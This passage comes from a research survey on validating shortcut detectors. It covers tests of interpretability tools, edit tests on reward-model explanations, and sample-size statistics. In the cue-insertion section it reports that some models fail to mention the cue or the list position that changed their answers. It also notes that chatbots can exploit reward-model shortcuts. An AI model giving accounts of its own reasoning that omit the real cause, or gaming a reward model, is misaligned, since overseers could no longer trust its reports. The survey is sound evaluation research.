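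Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tool do better on implanted behaviours. Suppose someone has trained a model to give clues about a secret word without revealing it. An auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation, and that concept is likely to be the secret word. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the conversation, such as the names max and min. Finding those names among the active concepts doesn't show whether they caused the error, which is what the auditor needs to know.

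The two benchmarks also set different tasks. In AuditBench, the agent must discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the predictor here is given a behaviour and a possible cause and must decide whether they are linked. A tool could help with discovery and still fail at prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reply that finding possible causes is often easy without such tools. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This is evidence about explaining behaviours that someone has already noticed, but it is little evidence about noticing them.

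Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach, because some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the experiment. The tools were allowed only to read activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment itself. Anyone who can edit the prompt can test a suspected feature directly instead of predicting its effect. This is also cheaper than validating a detector, since the CHIVE investigations that supplied the test items cost about $1.90 each in fees for the investigating model. The tools would be most useful where no clean edit exists, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. The negative result is only indirect evidence about such cases.

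### Explanations of reward models

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train chatbots to write responses that score highly, so a chatbot can learn to exploit a shortcut in the reward model. Reliance on a feature is easy to measure because the output is a single number, but the feature could be anything about a response, including its tone. UNMASK's patterns, which have to fit into a line of code, would miss many of these features.

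He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to explain in plain words why a reward model preferred one response to another. An explanation might be "answers the question directly before adding context". They test each explanation with two edits:

- *Add*: a language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward.
- *Remove*: a language model removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its reward.

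They also use the outcomes to improve the explainer. They train it on pairs of explanations in which the preferred one passed both tests and the rejected one did not. The next table gives the success rates on 300 new pairs of responses for a reward model called FsfairX. For these results, RewardExplainer was based on Qwen3-4B.

| Source of explanations | Add | Remove | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from a fixed list | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
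| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| RewardExplainer, before training on edit outcomes | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| RewardExplainer, after training on edit outcomes | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

An edit succeeds if the reward moves in the expected direction by any amount. If an explanation were wrong and the edit moved the reward up or down at random, each test would succeed half the time and both would succeed a quarter of the time. Most rates in the table are below 50%, probably because the percentages include explanations that the editing model could not use, such as when both responses already had the described behaviour. The three percentages in the last row support this, since they match whole numbers out of 900, the number of explanations RewardExplainer wrote. The rates therefore probably reflect both how often an explanation describes a real difference between the responses and how often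 the reward model responds to that difference. Testers should report these separately, set a minimum change in reward, and measure how often an irrelevant edit of the same size succeeds.

Edits can also have side effects. In one published example, the explanation was that a response "invites the user to specify the type of wave". The lower-scoring response ended with the irrelevant question "Are there water waves on the moon?" The edit replaced this with a question about which kind of wave the user meant, and the reward rose from −4.2 to −1.7. The rise could be due to adding the new question or removing the old one. Reber and colleagues' method, designed partly for reward models, edits twice so that both versions contain the same side effects. He and colleagues instead compare each edited response with the original.

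They also used the explanations to find features that a reward model shouldn't favour, such as padding and overconfident wording. They added these features to the worse response in many pairs and trained the reward model to prefer the better response anyway. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy on a benchmark that tests for such features from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data, as a control, raised it to 76.2%, so only 2.5 of the 8.5 points are specific to the new examples. For the other two reward models, these specific gains were 3.1 and 0.4 points.

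### Whether a model mentions the cue it followed

The easiest detector to run is asking the model for its reasons, or reading the reasoning it writes before answering. A *cue-insertion test* checks this kind of explanation by adding a cue to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The tester compares the answers with and without the cue to see whether it had an effect, then checks whether the model mentions the cue as a reason.

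Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran the test with two kinds of cue. The first was a user's opinion, given while asking whether someone in a story had behaved badly. The second was a hint in a multiple-choice exam question, and they used five kinds of hint, including the professor's opinion. They sampled ten answers with the cue and ten without it. They said the cue *mattered* if it made the suggested answer at least 50 percentage points more frequent, and *did not matter* if the change was at most 15 points. In both cases, they showed the model one of its answers that agreed with the cue and asked why it had given it.

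The models gave these explanations after answering, with their separate reasoning mode turned off. For the exam questions, the researchers also told them to write a brief explanation before the final answer. The table shows how often an explanation gave the cue as the reason, based on 150 cases per column for each model. "Trained" models had learned from CHIVE's explanations of other behaviours, and Claude Opus 4.8 explained the other models' answers as an outside observer.

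| Source of explanation | Opinion, mattered | Opinion, did not matter | Exam hint, mattered | Exam hint, did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 about Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| Opus 4.8 about Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

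Without the extra training, the models almost never mentioned the user's opinion, even when it had changed their answer. After training, Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the cue 82% of the time when the cue had made no difference, so its explanations were nearly useless for telling these cases from those where the cue mattered. A tester who looked only at cases where the cue mattered would miss this and conclude that training had made the model far more honest. Only the larger model learned to distinguish the two kinds of case to some extent. A cue-insertion test therefore needs both kinds, just as a test of any other detector needs models that ignore the feature.

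The form of the question matters too. When the researchers asked directly whether removing the cue would change the answer, the untrained Qwen3-8B answered yes nearly every time. The untrained Qwen3.5-397B answered no to every question about an opinion and to most questions about exam hints. Neither model's answers were much use as evidence of whether the cue affected its answer to a particular prompt.

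The labels can be wrong for individual answers. If a cue raises the frequency of answer B from 40% to 90%, up to four in nine of the B answers might have occurred without it, so a model may be right not to mention the cue in those cases. The exam questions also give an unintended clue to whether a hint mattered, because the model's answer is more likely to be correct when the hint makes no difference. An outside reader can therefore do fairly well by attributing wrong answers to the hint. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think this probably helped Opus.

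They also ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning turned on, and published two examples. One prompt asked the model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 responses when the show was at the top of the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was at the end. In its reasoning, the model said it chose the show because it was popular. Popularity may have played some part, but the model didn't mention the show's position in the list, which mattered more.

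The other prompt described the American president Woodrow Wilson as "the world's first fascist dictator" in an invented history. In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson, as in real history. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model portrayed the character this way in only 3 of 30. In 27 of the 30 original responses, the reasoning contained nothing about how to portray Wilson, so a developer reading it could not have predicted the result. The researchers selected both examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such omissions are.

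Inserted cues may be easier to explain than natural ones, because each prompt contains one conspicuous hint and the tester knows what to look for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts (2026) in which a training method gained 35 percentage points on inserted cues but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

A model might still have better information about itself than an outsider does. To test this, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the results of prompt edits. Each model learned to predict its own behaviour and, in a separate run, the other model's behaviour from the same data. Each predicted the other model as well as that model predicted itself. An earlier study with the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction on inserted cues, so the question remains open. For now, a developer has little reason to trust a model's account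 of its own shortcuts more than a well-informed outsider's guess, and should check either one by editing the prompt.

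## Choosing tests and reading results that disagree

Some of these tests take minutes and others require training dozens of models, and they support different claims. Suppose a team has trained a small classifier to label readers' comments as toxic or not. A detector has flagged 235 of 1,000 common tokens, including "gay" and "Muslim", and the team wants to know which flags are correct.

Before running any test, the team has to check that the classifier is reasonably accurate, because a poor model's errors often come from underfitting or from confusing similar classes, as *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) points out. The team also has to decide which tokens are genuine evidence of toxicity. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) distinguishes useful from misleading effects of words that classifiers associate with toxicity, such as insults and mentions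 of identity. For example, "idiot" is useful evidence in "you're an idiot" but misleading in "I felt like an idiot". The team has left plain insults off its list of 1,000, since finding that the model relies on them wouldn't show a fault.

### An order for the tests

| Test | Work | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on planted shortcuts | Train a few models, once | The detector can find shortcuts of this type |
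| Run the detector on a clean model | Train a few more, once | The flags depend on what the model uses |
| Screen conflict cases | Count existing predictions | The model errs more often where the token misleads |
| Make counterfactual edits | Hundreds of edits per token, plus human checks | This model relies on the token |
| Retrain | Several runs, plus controls | Removing the token improves the model |

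The conflict screen takes less work than calibration, but calibration comes first because the work it requires doesn't grow with the number of flags. If the detector fails calibration, the team can drop it before checking any individual tokens.

The planted shortcuts should resemble the suspected ones in type and strength. The team suspects ordinary words for which about 80% of the comments containing them are toxic. It therefore picks 40 neutral words, such as "kettle" and "harbour", and inserts them into comments so that 80% of the comments with each word are toxic. The clean model's training data contain the same words equally often under both labels. The team then uses the spurious score or Δp to confirm that the model trained with the planted shortcuts relies on each word and the clean model doesn't. For a related reason, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity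 of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, advise choosing a repair method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem. They found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another.

Calibrating a detector on a few planted shortcuts gives only a rough estimate of its detection rate. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The detector described three clearly, but it described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without shortcuts. These results are encouraging, but three out of four is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

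The conflict screen uses comments that contain the token but are labeled "not toxic". If the classifier classifies 30% of the non-toxic comments with "gay" as toxic, but only 4% of those without it, the word is worth testing. The screen eliminated nothing in the UNMASK study, so the team uses it only to decide which tokens to edit first.

Editing the comments is the first step that tests whether this classifier relies on the word "gay". The team replaces it with another word that fits the sentence, so "a gay couple moved in" becomes "a young couple moved in". They leave out comments whose correct label would change, such as "that's so gay" used as an insult. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) calls these cases asymmetric counterfactuals.

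The team needs to retrain the model only if it wants to repair it, and the repair needs its own edit test. The 2018 study compared three repairs. One replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, but the resulting model still associated the placeholder with toxicity, giving it a score of 0.54 by itself. Another trained the model to give similar outputs when identity terms changed, and single identity terms then averaged a toxicity of 0.12.

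### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose the detector flags 36 of the 40 planted words in the model that uses them and 8 of the 40 in the clean model. Its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 candidate tokens are real shortcuts. The detector then produces the following flags:

| | Real shortcuts | Other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
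| Not flagged | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 235 flags are right, or about 19%. In general,

share of flags that are right = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π)),

where h is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of candidates that are real shortcuts. With 200 real shortcuts among the 1,000 tokens, the same detector would be right 53% of the time. Nobody knows π in advance, but the team can estimate it by making edits for a random sample of candidates.

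The calibration is also uncertain. With 40 words per model, the 95% confidence intervals run from 76% to 97% for the detection rate and from 9% to 36% for the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right would range from about 10%, with both rates at the worst ends of their intervals, to about 36%, with both at the best.

Running an edit test on every flagged token helps much more than slightly improving the detector. If the test has 80% power, it confirms about 36 of the 45 real shortcuts. A two-sided test at the 5% level also wrongly finds a shift in the suspected direction for 2.5% of the 190 unused tokens, or about 5. About 88% of the confirmed tokens are then real shortcuts, provided that the edits have no side effects. However, the list now omits 14 real shortcuts, because the detector never flagged 5 and the edit test failed to confirm 9.

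### How many pairs an edit test needs

The team decides that a mean shift of 0.05 in the probability of "toxic" is the smallest that matters. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the number of original and edited pairs it needs is

n = (z₀.₉₇₅ + z₀.₈₀)² s² / δ² = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 0.3² / 0.05² ≈ 283,

where s is the standard deviation and δ the smallest shift of interest. The two z-values correspond to a two-sided 5% level and 80% power. A shift of 0.10 would take 71 pairs and a shift of 0.03 would take 785. A pilot of 30 or so pairs gives a first estimate of s. The assumed 0.3 is realistic, since the mean shifts and t-values that Ravuru and Srivastava report for BERT on MNLI imply standard deviations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

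Few of their tests were this large. Only one of their ten MNLI patterns had more than 283 pairs. The pattern of "always" with "never", which their test left undecided, had 27 pairs. They would have needed about 117 to detect an effect of the size they observed at their 1% significance level.

With 283 pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.035 on either side of the observed mean shift. If that mean is zero, the team can rule out a shift of 0.05 but not one of 0.03. A report of "no significant effect" is therefore incomplete without the interval.

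The formula assumes independent pairs. Three rewrites of the same comment, or 20 comments from one argument, contain less information than the same number of unrelated comments. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such clusters made the standard error up to three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage. Miller also gives a version of the formula for models whose answers vary from one run to the next,

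n = (z₀.₉₇₅ + z₀.₈₀)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance of the true differences between the two conditions, σ² is the average variance of repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers per question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. A classifier gives the same probability every time, so the σ² terms are zero.

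Testing all 235 flags with 283 pairs each takes 66,505 pairs. In Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI run, writing and checking the edits for 1,328 pairs cost $7.12 in fees, or about half a cent per pair. At that rate the team would pay around $360. It would pay more if each of its edits removes only one token, because a single edit in Ravuru and Srivastava's run could count towards several patterns. Human checking would cost far more, since at half a minute per pair it would take over 550 hours. The team therefore has people check a random sample of pairs for each token, and every pair for the tokens it plans to act on.

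### When two tests give different answers

Two tests don't necessarily disagree when only one gives a significant result. Suppose deleting "gay" lowers the probability of "toxic" by 0.08 ± 0.03, while editing it lowers the probability by 0.04 ± 0.05. Only the first result is significant, but the difference between them is 0.04, with a margin of about ± 0.06 if the two samples are independent, so the tests may well agree.

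Sarpong and Commey suggest a sequence of checks for attribution methods that disagree, and it works for tests too. A team whose tests disagree first checks that both measure the same output and treat the same unit as a feature, since one may delete a piece of a word while the other replaces the whole word. The team then compares what each test puts in the token's place and estimates the random error in each. The difference needs an explanation only if it remains after these checks.

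| Results | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion has an effect, edits have none | The gap made the text unnatural, or the edit expressed the same cue in other words | Swap in an unrelated word that fits the sentence; delete random tokens for comparison |
| Edits have an effect, but accuracy doesn't drop after retraining without the token | The new model uses a duplicate of the feature, or the token is too rare to affect accuracy | Run the detector and the edit test on the new model |
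| Edits have an effect, but retraining brings no out-of-distribution gain | The new model relies more on another shortcut, the token predicts the label in the new data too, or the test set is too small | Count the token's labels in the new data; measure accuracy where it misleads; edit other suspected cues |
| Retraining brings an out-of-distribution gain, but edits have no effect on the original model | Masking or rebalancing helped in some other way, the gain is chance, or the edits missed a real effect | Repeat with matched controls and several training runs; add pairs to the edit test |

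The first conflict is common when a language model writes the edits. Told to remove "gay" and preserve the meaning, it may turn "a gay couple" into "two married men". *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) conjectures that toxicity classifiers also associate indirect references like this with toxicity. If so, the edit removes the word but leaves another cue. Changing "gay" to "young" removes both. If the classifier's output shifts only after this second edit, that suggests the classifier responds to the topic and not just the word.

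The second conflict is no reason to doubt the edit test, because the two results are about different models, as in the example of the director's name and ID number.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) give a clear example of the third conflict. They made pictures of city and country cars with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. Each matched the type of car in 95% of training pictures. An ordinary model's accuracy dropped 14.6 points when only the background was misleading and 11.3 when only the object was. They then trained a model to improve accuracy on its worst-performing group, with groups based on the background alone. The drop from a misleading background shrank to 4.2 points, but the drop from a misleading object grew to 26.9. The repair worked on the shortcut it targeted, but a test set with many misleading objects would have shown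 a decline in accuracy.

The new data may also be unsuitable. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular out-of-distribution benchmarks don't change the spurious correlation in a way that hurts models relying on it. A warning sign is that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also have higher accuracy on the new data. But *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can result from averaging over a mixture of examples. Even a benchmark with the warning sign may therefore contain comments on which the shortcut fails, so the team should look separately at non-toxic comments containing "gay".

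This subset may be small. When two models classify the same comments, only those that exactly one of them gets right help to show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this to work out the smallest gain that a comparison will detect 80% of the time, approximately

2.8 × √(d/n),

where d is the share of such comments. With 400 comments and d = 10%, it is 4.4 points. A real gain of 2 points would usually go unnoticed.

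Ravuru and Srivastava's work on film reviews is an example of the fourth conflict. They had found no effect when they edited eight patterns of sentiment words in IMDB, but they retrained BERT on those patterns anyway. Deep feature reweighting raised accuracy on SST-2 from 87.84% to 88.99%, but lowered it on Yelp reviews from 91.41% to 90.66% and on tweets from 78.95% to 75.28%. Someone who had tested only on SST-2 could have reported the gain as confirmation of the flags. These figures come from a single training run, and the mix of gains and losses is more likely due to chance or a side effect of the retraining than to the removal of a shortcut.

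### What a validation report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. It includes the output under study, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the random seeds and the known weaknesses of the method. A report on flagged shortcuts needs these details and several more:

- which model the team tested, and whether any result comes from a retrained or altered version of it
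- how many candidates the detector considered, where they came from and how many it flagged
- who decided that each feature was spurious, and under what definition of the task
- the type and strength of the planted shortcuts, the evidence that the model relied on them, and the counts behind the detection and false-alarm rates
- the number of edits attempted and accepted, the share that kept the correct label according to people, and the mean shift with its confidence interval for every token tested, including those with no effect
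- for a repair, the number of training runs, the results for matched controls, and accuracy both where the token misleads and elsewhere
- any tests that disagreed, and what the team did to find out why
- an estimate of how many shortcuts the detector missed, and how the team made it.

The last item is the hardest to supply. The planted words suggest that the detector misses 10% of shortcuts, but natural shortcuts may be harder to find, so the true figure could be higher. Running the edit test on a random sample of unflagged tokens is more direct. If the team tests 100 of the 765 and none shows an effect that holds up in a second test, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the 765, or 23 tokens, have effects large enough for the test to catch reliably. This limit is loose when the true number is 5. The method also misses any token that the model can replace with another cue,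 unless the edits remove both.

A third method compares the flags with a list that other people drew up. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava's ten patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities that the dataset's annotators labelled, and missed "male" and "female". An alternative list of the ten single words most strongly associated with a label covered none, because all ten were insults. Nobody tested whether the model relied on the two missing identities, so six out of eight isn't a detection rate for shortcuts.

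All three estimates apply only to the kinds of features that the team planted, sampled or listed. A detector that scores single tokens can't flag sarcasm or the length of a comment, so the report should also name the kinds of shortcuts that the detector couldn't have found.
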